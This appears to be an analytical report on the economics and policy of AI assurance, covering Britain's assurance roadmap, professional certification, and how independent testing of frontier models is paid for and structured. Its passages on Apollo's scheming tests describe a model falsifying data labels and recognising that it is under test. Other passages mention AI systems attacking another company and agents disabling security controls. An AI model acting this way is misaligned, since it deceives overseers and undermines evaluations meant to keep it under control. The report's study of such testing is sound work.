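The British and global figures are also inconsistent. DSIT's £1.01 billion is about $1.3 billion at 2024 exchange rates, which is nearly half of Grand View's estimate of the world market for 2025 and about 80% of Juniper's for 2023. No country plausibly has 80% of the world market, even though DSIT believes that Britain's industry is larger relative to its economy than those of the United States, Germany and France. DSIT must be counting a great deal of consultancy and internal work that Grand View and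 Juniper leave out.

Estimates of what British companies could earn vary widely with the market estimate used. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways calculate that they could earn almost $24 billion, or £18 billion, in 2030 if they won 8.5% of the market as Juniper estimates it, matching Britain's share of the global cyber security market in 2022. The same share of Grand View's estimate would be about $630 million, or roughly £500 million, half of what DSIT thinks the industry already adds to the economy. An entrepreneur would do better to count the organisations that have a reason to buy a particular service and ask a few of them what they would pay.

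### What holds buyers back

Frontier Economics gives four reasons why the British industry is smaller than it could be. First, buyers know less than sellers about quality, as in Akerlof's used-car market. This applies to assessors as well as to AI products, since a hospital that cannot judge a sepsis model probably cannot judge the firm that offers to test it. Second, assurance also benefits people who do not pay for it, as the University of Michigan's study benefited other hospitals. Third, uncertainty about AI and its regulation makes firms reluctant to invest. Fourth, suppliers, buyers and standards bodies may each wait for the others to act first.

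DSIT's research on buyers includes a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% said they felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems comply with existing British rules. Nearly all had heard of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but far fewer knew of conformity assessment (61%) or red teaming (35%), in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Firms that sell red teaming may therefore need to explain it to potential customers first.

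DSIT found that most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation, as the government's advisers had found in 2021. Demand is strongest in industries that were already used to outside checks, and the specialists' main customers include financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, reports that a growing number of British companies want to review the AI systems they use. DSIT also cites the DRCF's finding that buyers increasingly look to the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits. Part of the demand for British assurance therefore depends on foreign legislators, who can postpone it, as the EU did in July 2026.

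The 2025 roadmap describes the problem from the side of the independent assessor and identifies four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

The quality of AI assurance is uncertain because nobody systematically checks the assessors. Some organisations certify people in AI assurance, but UKAS has not accredited any of them. Many tools are also in doubt. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum study as suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. In DSIT's earlier account of the same study, the 38% includes tools that only mention such a measure.

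Skills are scarce because the work draws on several professions. Someone who audits a hiring model needs to understand machine learning, employment law, and how a personnel department actually uses the scores. The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study what auditors need to know. They found that there is no clear route into the job and that training courses are expensive or of little practical use, so firms mostly train their own staff.

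Assessors also struggle to get the information they need. Depending on the service, they may need only the developer's documents, or also the training data and the model's parameters. Customers worry about trade secrets and may not have kept proper records. One technical remedy is a secure computing environment in which an auditor can run tests without taking anything away. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A cheaper remedy is to agree in advance what each type of assessment requires, so that customers know what they will have to share before the contract begins.

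The need to innovate is a barrier because testing methods have to keep up with the models, and independent firms see little of how developers build them. The roadmap acknowledges that market incentives to invest in new methods are weak. If an assessor spends a year inventing a better test, customers may still be content with the old one because it is cheaper and easier to pass.

### Why the government began with certificates for people

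The roadmap discusses three ways to improve the quality of assessors. For a firm that tests hospital software, for example, the government could support a certificate for each tester, a certificate for the firm's method of measuring errors, or accreditation of the firm itself by UKAS.

Certifying assessment methods would make different firms' results easier to compare, and international standards could help British firms sell abroad. But assessors often combine several methods to suit the customer, and the standards are new. The roadmap warns that certification could imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to adopt better methods as they appear. Certification would also be slow. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has kept many firms out.

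Accrediting the firms would give customers a recognised mark and a public register to search, but AI assurance covers so many services that it is hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. UKAS can accredit bodies that certify AI management systems, as it has done with BSI, because ISO/IEC 42001 specifies what they should audit. Most other kinds of AI assurance have no equivalent standard.

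The government thinks certificates for individuals have the greatest potential in the near term. A person can learn general skills before the industry agrees on exact methods, and the certificate remains useful if those methods change. The government could also model certification on the work of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for the cyber security industry. BCS, the professional body for computing, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals. Even so, in its roadmap the government considers it too early for a regulated profession and suggests starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

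This order makes sense if the main problem is incompetence, and there is some evidence that experience is scarce. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. But in Gujarat, pollution auditors' reports improved when researchers changed the auditors' incentives, so lack of skill was not the problem there. The roadmap proposes a voluntary code of ethics for assessors but no change to who chooses and pays them.

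Certificates for people are also the least useful to the eventual buyer. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public did not want to study how assurance works. They looked for familiar brands, certificates and kitemarks, and would not trust a developer's own assurance. A product certificate could meet that need, but a patient will never see the qualifications of whoever audited the hospital's software.

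The roadmap nevertheless puts certification of AI products "beyond the scope of this work". It gives no reason, stating only that its approach would complement a product scheme if one appeared. One likely explanation is that product certification needs settled technical standards, which do not yet exist. Another is that a general certificate for AI would overlap with the approval systems that regulators already have for cars, medical devices and other products. Both are reasonable grounds for caution. But compulsory product checks give assessors a steady income from medical devices and some European machinery, so the roadmap leaves out the measure most likely to create customers.

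The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American Center for Democracy & Technology studied whether AI assurance is ready to become a profession. The institute is more hopeful about voluntary demand. It argues, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, that companies may adopt assurance to protect their reputations, win customers' trust, and show investors that they have reduced the risk of an expensive failure. A recognised profession could strengthen these incentives, because investors would have some reason to believe the assessor.

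This is plausible for companies that already fear bad publicity, such as the facial recognition company Corsight. It is less convincing for the rest of the market, where a company that wants a favourable report can choose what the assessor examines. Professional standards would help if they let an auditor refuse a contract that excludes the riskiest part of a system, and if the client could not hire an uncertified auditor instead.

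Trainers may well be the first to profit from a new profession. Assuming, as a guess, that a quarter of the 12,572 workers each bought a £2,000 course and examination, the trainers would earn about £6.3 million.

### What has followed the roadmap

The consortium meant to build the profession followed in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. In its first year it is supposed to write the code of ethics, help define the skills assessors need, and map the information they need from customers. It can start designing a certificate or register only after that. Assessors will therefore probably have to wait until at least the second half of 2027 for a certificate from the scheme, and AI models will have changed several times by then.

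The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and reduce the risks of highly capable AI, a more ambitious aim than helping a hospital check its software. The first round of applications was planned for spring 2026. At £500,000 per project, the fund would pay for 22 projects. It is much larger than the government's previous competition, which shared just over £500,000 among four teams working on bias, but it equals only about 1% of the industry's estimated annual value added. Grants can pay start-ups to develop tests, but the start-ups will still need customers.

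In 2026 CREST, a private body that accredits companies that test computer security, introduced an accreditation for firms that test AI, without waiting for the consortium. The roadmap had described the market as too immature for accreditation to achieve much, but accreditation suits security testing better than AI assurance as a whole. The testers' task is fairly clear, because an attack on a system either works or fails, and many large companies already buy security tests every year and know how to specify them. Gartner's forecast, which covers far more than testing, also suggests that spending on AI security is growing quickly. However, a firm that is good at breaking into AI systems may still be bad at judging whether a medical summary has left out something important.

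Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had asked for much more than the government offered. They proposed £10 million in early grants, £50 million in prizes and other payments for solving specific problems, and a three-year timetable for compulsory standards on AI risk, safety and security. They would apply the standards only to significant risks, such as AI in critical infrastructure. They compare them to emissions limits, which led companies to invest in cleaner technology. Compulsory standards would increase demand for assurance more than a professional certificate would, but they would also impose costs on AI companies.

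Frontier Economics' list of possible policies also includes accreditation for assurance products and incentives to buy assurance. The roadmap takes up the firm's suggestions on research, consortia and professionals, but includes no new incentive for buyers. Keir Starmer's government wrote the roadmap, and it does not bind the government that followed.

Public purchasing could create demand without a new law. In 2024 DSIT was developing AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire that companies use to assess how they manage AI, and hoped to build it into government purchasing. Suppliers fill in the questionnaire themselves, so it creates no work for outside assessors. But if the government required an independent check from 1,000 of its suppliers each year, at £30,000 each, assessors would earn £30 million a year, nearly three times the size of the innovation fund.

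## Paying for independent tests of the most capable models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. Much of the harm people fear from these models, such as large cyberattacks or a developer losing control of its AI system, would fall on people who never bought the product, so customers have little reason to pay for tests of these risks. But donors and some of the developers committed large sums to outside testing in 2026.

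### Who tests the models

Developers run most of the tests on their own models, but governments pay for some outside testing. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute had four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

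Even a government institute depends on the developer for access and time. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the institute had not been able to verify that the final safeguards against cyberattacks worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on the company's statement.

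METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, relies mainly on donations. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models, and that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, several times the size of Britain's AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

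Apollo Research, a London organisation, specialises in tests for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. It has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Outside testers usually get a model shortly before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had two weeks with one OpenAI model, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such short testing periods, combined with limited access and information, can make the tests less rigorous.

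Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

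Suppose Astra falsifies labels only when it does not recognise a test. If it recognises half of the tests, its true rate of falsification is about 0.34%. If it recognises 99% of them but mentions this only half the time, its true rate is 17%. Another month of the same tests would not settle which rate is right. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to have deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

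### Assessors inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons why a test of the final version comes too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the stage of development at which outsiders usually test.

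In September 2026 several frontier developers promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

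Anthropic was the first to act. It announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture that month, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that METR had started to receive employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. Outsiders learn much more than they would from Anthropic alone, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

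OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, in tests and in OpenAI's own daily use, and for anything in training that would encourage this behavior.

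The non-profit Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like". It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

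This falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

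Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shares the criticism but welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary. Under one of Apollo's more awkward terms, which he quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can therefore keep some embarrassing facts out of the report by refusing to confirm them, but Apollo can report the refusal.

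| Tester | Who funds it | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Models before release, by agreement with the developer |
| METR | Mostly donors | Employee-like at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI |
| Transluce | OpenAI pays only computing and on-site costs for the pilot | Selected models and tests at OpenAI for six weeks |
| Apollo Research | Investors, customers and some donors | Agreed topics at OpenAI for four months |
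| Accenture | Anthropic and Accenture itself | Employee-like at Anthropic |

### How Apollo Research became a company

Apollo Research started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles administration for a project without its own legal status. The American funder Open Philanthropy supported Apollo that year and later recommended another $2,178,700 (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*). Apollo also did paid work early on, including a contract with the British institute to develop tests for deception.

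Donations were hard to rely on. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (December 2024) reported that the organisation was still looking for long-term donors who would commit at least a million a year, and that its leaders spent much of their time raising money.

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand for its tests was growing quickly and would be hard for a non-profit to meet. It raised money from investors, including Juniper Ventures, the firm behind the $276 billion market forecast. It now has a separate product team, whose first product was software that monitors AI agents as they write code. Donors still fund some of its research and its governance work.

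Donors had paid for much of the research that the new company wanted to use. Apollo had an outside firm value this intellectual property, and the company bought it from the non-profit at that price. Otherwise investors would have benefited from the donations without paying for them.

Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of profit. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, it will have two mission directors, which keeps their share of the votes at a third. Mission directors can make sure the board discusses the mission, but the other directors have enough votes to abandon it.

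### Products meant to reduce extreme risks

On the same day, Apollo's chief executive argued for this kind of business in *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026). He argues that some tools both make very capable AI safer and earn a profit. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can competently run a research project that would take an expert six months or more.

His argument depends on whether work for today's customers also helps with more dangerous systems later. Monitoring is his best example. A software company wants to know if its coding agent is about to delete a database, and an AI developer wants to know if a much more capable agent is disabling security controls. Both need software that reads an agent's actions and stops the harmful ones. A firm with thousands of ordinary customers will see many more failures than a laboratory that studies only catastrophic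 ones, so it can improve its product faster. Similarly, access controls that stop a dishonest employee may also stop a misbehaving model.

Hobbhahn also thinks safety research will need more money than donors can quickly provide. He expects an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. He compares the possible market to computer security, which accounts for about 5% to 10% of IT spending. The same share of the AI software spending that Forrester's forecast implies for 2030 would be $11 billion to $23 billion. But most customers would spend that money to prevent ordinary failures such as leaked data. Their spending would reduce extreme risks only if preventing those risks is similar enough to preventing ordinary failures.

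Hobbhahn concedes that this is unproven, even for monitoring. If future AI works very differently, or if making it safe depends mainly on new theory, building products today is a distraction. He also excludes theoretical research and most work on AI governance, because they have no clear customers and a company would soon drop them for something that sells.

The main objection is that a company will drift from its mission, a danger Hobbhahn himself describes. A company begins by selling safety tests to AI developers. The developers then ask for tests of how capable their models are and for simulated tasks on which the models can practise, and this work pays better. Or the company finds that there are too few frontier developers to support it and turns to ordinary businesses, from whose problems it may learn nothing about scheming. At each step, somebody can argue that the extra income will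 help safety in the long run, and Hobbhahn worries about this argument because it is sometimes correct.

He replies that firms with no interest in extreme risks would do worse. Ordinary markets tend to respond after something has gone wrong, whereas a catastrophe has to be prevented the first time. He expects that people who understand the danger will build better tools, and may set standards that other firms follow. A reader who commented on the essay goes further, arguing that successful start-ups often change direction, so it is better to build whatever sells and return to safety later with more money and staff. This is less convincing, because investors in a profitable business may see no reason to return to safety.

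Another objection is that safety firms can help developers race. Goodfire, for example, makes tools for examining what happens inside an AI model. It will monitor and debug training runs at OpenAI, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. A developer that finds faults in training sooner gets a safer model, but it also gets a better one and can start on the next. Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay sees this as an advantage, since companies will pay for safety work that makes AI more reliable even if no law requires it.

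Both points can be true of the same sale. The worry about racing applies most to tools that improve training and less to software that monitors a finished agent, although Hobbhahn admits that developers could also use monitors to study capabilities. Mowshowitz also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, a safety firm can turn down a very large offer, but developers value safety tools for more than reassuring the public.

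### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the whole company instead of only its models. A test of the model alone would not reveal whether somebody could steal it from the company's computers. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

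The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
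| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with much deeper access | Risks across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect deception by the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels, which could include the model's internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews, and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. For example, a developer might claim that it monitors every AI agent it uses internally. At the first level, an auditor could test the monitor the company supplied. At the second, the auditor might compare the company's records with what its engineers say. At the fourth, the auditor would have to rule out a hidden group of unmonitored agents, and nobody yet knows how to do that without unlimited access.

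Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. This would avoid a weakness of product certificates such as UL's, which customers may still rely on after the product has been updated several times. But a developer that changes its models every few weeks would need almost continuous auditing, which would be expensive.

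The proposal has contributors from METR, Apollo, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents. They know the practical problems better than most people, but several of their organizations would get work from the proposal, so they have an interest in concluding that developers need more auditing.

### When the audited company pays

Suppose an assessor earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer. A harsh report on that developer could cost the assessor 40% of its income, while a lenient one would probably cost it nothing for years. To limit this conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

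Anthropic's agreement with Accenture shows how difficult it is to pay for independent tests. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better and says that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and helps other businesses adopt AI.

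On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders published an open letter on embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, and that no payment depend on what they find. Accenture does not appear to meet the first condition. In its favour, it has annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so losing Anthropic's fees would hurt it much less than it would hurt a small non-profit or start-up. But a finding that Claude was dangerous could damage Accenture's much larger business of helping companies use AI.

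An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on the developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says flatly that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those companies' employees work in the same building as METR. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder listed free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives. At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it has since stopped accepting them from frontier developers' staff.

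Gyges's more serious point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR's right to report on redactions helps, since Anthropic would at least have to remove METR publicly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers pay for audits without choosing their auditors. Developers that joined the scheme would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, finance their work and assign them to developers. An auditor would lose no income by angering a developer, and developers could not pick the most lenient auditor.

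The pollution experiment in Gujarat is good evidence for this design. The researchers got more truthful reports by assigning auditors to plants at random, paying them from a central fund and having other engineers repeat some of the measurements. But checking an AI auditor would be much harder, because an engineer can measure a chimney again in a day, while a second team might need months to decide whether a model schemes.

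The federation's plan also has two practical weaknesses. First, joining is optional, so a developer that expects bad results can stay out and hire its own assessor. Government buyers or insurers could change this by accepting only audits from the clearinghouse. Second, neutral assignment works only if there are several qualified auditors to choose from. If only two or three organisations can do tests like Apollo's, the clearinghouse will have little choice of auditor, and excluding any of them will leave a serious gap.

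### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring outside assessment. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets the developers do this themselves. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 goes further. Developers that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or they look for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. Following the code is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act. Under the code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define the term. An evaluator given three days and one given four months could both say their access was appropriate.

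California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required an independent audit every year, but the governor vetoed it. California also considered requiring outside checks for driverless cars, then left the checking mostly to the companies.

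A bill introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The government would be in charge of the assessment, as it is in the FDA's review of medical devices, though developers might hire private firms to help them prepare. Most outside testing in the United States currently depends on companies' promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes its pilot as part of fulfilling that pledge.

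### Who is buying

The largest public commitment is between Anthropic and Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, nearly twice the total of roughly $110 million for outside work on robotaxis, AI medical devices, European machine sensors and AI agents. However, this is an expected investment, not a record of fees paid. Accenture presumably hopes to recover its own investment from other customers.

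The pilots at OpenAI are much smaller. If each member of a six-person team costs $300,000 a year, which is a guess, four months of work costs $600,000, excluding computing. If eight developers each paid for four such teams all year, they would spend about $58 million in total. A specialist firm could be profitable with part of that revenue, but it would have only eight possible customers, and any of them could decide to do the work itself.

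Governments buy a small amount of this testing, for example through the British institute's contract with Apollo and the European AI Office's contract with METR. Neither contract depends on a developer's willingness to pay. Donors fund much of the rest and expect no service in return.

Ordinary businesses are the largest group of possible customers. Hobbhahn expects companies that use AI agents to want tools to monitor and control them. He lists other firms that sell related services, such as Irregular and Gray Swan, which work on computer security and attack models to find their faults. Apollo plans to start with the companies furthest ahead in building or using agents, then adapt its monitor for a broader market. With those customers, Apollo would no longer depend on a few developers, but the customers would have the most influence over what it builds next.

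## How product safety differs from work on long-term societal risk

Apollo Research plans to learn about dangerous AI by selling monitors to ordinary businesses. This plan assumes that product failures and catastrophes have a lot in common. Some of the engineering is the same, but the evidence and incentives are very different.

To assess product safety, a robot maker might measure how often its person detector misses a worker. The developer of a frontier model might instead test for a risk to society, such as whether the model could help someone with no training in biology make a dangerous virus.

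| | Person detector | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What the work studies | One machine in a known kind of workplace | A general-purpose model, the people who might misuse it, and society's defences |
| Which harms count | Injury, death and damage to property | Mass death, or harm to society as a whole |
| What evidence exists | Staged approaches, accident records and recordings from factories | Substitute tasks, simulations and arguments |
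| Who suffers | Workers near the arm | Mostly people who have never used the model |
| Who can act | The maker and the factory owner | Developers, governments, and companies that supply biological materials |
| What counts as success | Misses stay below a stated limit | The catastrophe never happens |

The robot maker can stage thousands of approaches and count the misses, but the developer can't do that with epidemics, so it might instead ask 200 novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model's help. If 30 of the 100 with the model succeed and only 10 of the 100 without it, the model clearly helps. But the chance of an epidemic also depends on how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and how quickly health services would respond. The developer can only guess at these, so the experiment cannot produce a failure rate like the robot maker's.

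It is also hard to tell whether the developer has succeeded. After a year, the robot maker can compare the number of injuries with its prediction. But if a year passes without an epidemic, the developer's precautions may have worked, or nobody may have tried to cause one.

The robot maker can fix its own detector, but if a frontier developer makes its model refuse dangerous requests, the user may just switch to a competitor's model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model. For biological weapons, this means screening purchases of the materials used to make them.

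The two kinds of work overlap when a small risk is repeated many times. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn that copying a system widely enough can make a minor risk intolerable. The AI researcher Andrew Critch calculates in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that for a million uses of AI to have even a 55% chance of all avoiding a terrible outcome, each use must have about a 99.99994% chance of avoiding it. One customer might accept a risk of one in 100,000, but over a million uses that risk makes the outcome almost certain.

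### What people mean by "AI safety"

Researchers disagree about whether to call both kinds of work "safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the usual engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the word has since undergone "concept creep", a psychologist's term for how words about harm gradually broaden in meaning. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children, but it now also covers adults shunning a colleague at work.

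"Safety" in AI now covers more kinds of harm, including systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and speculative catastrophes, such as a superintelligent AI taking control. It also covers milder harm, such as a chatbot that leaves its users anxious. Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the broader meaning is progress. They think it encourages developers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people and to state which harms they have dealt with. But they also quote a journalist who asks readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency having to prevent discrimination as well.

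The practical danger for a buyer is paying for evidence about the wrong harm. UL 3115 covers fairness and privacy as well as robustness, so a customer worried about injuries needs to ask what the assessor found about that risk. Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", where a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. For example, a new person detector might be more accurate on average but still miss every worker who kneels.

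In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad field rooted in engineering practice. They worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction excludes researchers who approach the subject differently, and makes people who doubt such predictions resist safety measures in general. To see what researchers study, they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined AI terms with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers up to 1 November 2023, when they closed it. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential works, then screened them all and kept 383.

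These papers cover eight types of risk and have 475 labels in all, because some cover more than one type. The largest group, with 110 papers, is noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that cause a model to fail. The next largest are poor monitoring (72), badly specified systems (66), weak control over what a system does (57), unsafe exploration while a system learns (54), deliberate attacks (49) and conditions that change over time (47). The smallest group, undesirable behaviour (20), includes work on AI that resists correction and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

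Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is good evidence that most peer-reviewed research on safe AI is not about extinction. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole because, as they acknowledge, it mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on extreme risks appears. Searching for "robust" will also turn up many papers on noisy data. Some of the 57 papers on weak control concern AI that pursues goals its designers did not intend, which is a central worry about catastrophe.

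The review is also a poor guide to what product makers would pay for. It excluded papers that were too specific to one application, so a study of a particular person detector would probably not have qualified. Only 7 of the 383 papers tested AI in the real world. The research has the same aims as safety engineering, but most of it provides little direct evidence about a finished machine.

Many people instead divide the field by time, into near-term and long-term risks. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers these terms increasingly misleading and wants to abandon them. In 2020 the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were below ten years. Calling something "long-term" is confusing if leading experts think it may happen this decade. Häggström says he sympathizes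 mostly with work on existential risk, but events have supported his point about the terms. By 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked another company, so AI that escapes its developer's control is no longer only a future problem.

In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch distinguishes safety from existential safety. He thinks safety usually means preventing acute harm, which happens at a particular place and time. Existential safety means preserving the human species, which a series of slower changes could also threaten without any single accident. He complains that people who worry about extinction use "AI safety" as a euphemism for existential safety, and he has often heard them say that the navigation of self-driving cars is "not really AI safety".

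On this view, a car and a superintelligence both raise AI safety questions, but solving the safety problems of one doesn't necessarily solve those of the other. Critch's terms are more useful to a buyer than "near-term" and "long-term" because they name the harm, though they don't identify who will pay to prevent it.

### Why the machine maker pays and the model developer does not

A company decides whether to buy a test by comparing its price with the part of the prevented loss that the company would otherwise bear. If the test has a price *C* and prevents an expected loss *B*, of which the company would bear a share *s*, the company will buy it if *sB* is more than *C*. Society as a whole gains whenever *B* is more than *C*.

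In the first invented example, a machine has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cause $20 million in losses, and a $200,000 test would find it. The expected saving is $2 million. The maker would bear 80% of the loss through recalls, compensation and cancelled orders, so the test is worth $1.6 million to the maker. The maker therefore buys the test, and would do so even if it bore only 11% of the loss.

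In the second, an AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a disaster that costs $10 billion, and a $2 million test would let the developer prevent it. The expected saving to society is $10 million. But the developer can lose no more than the $500 million it is worth, so the test is worth only $500,000 to it. The developer declines the test, although society would have gained a net $8 million.

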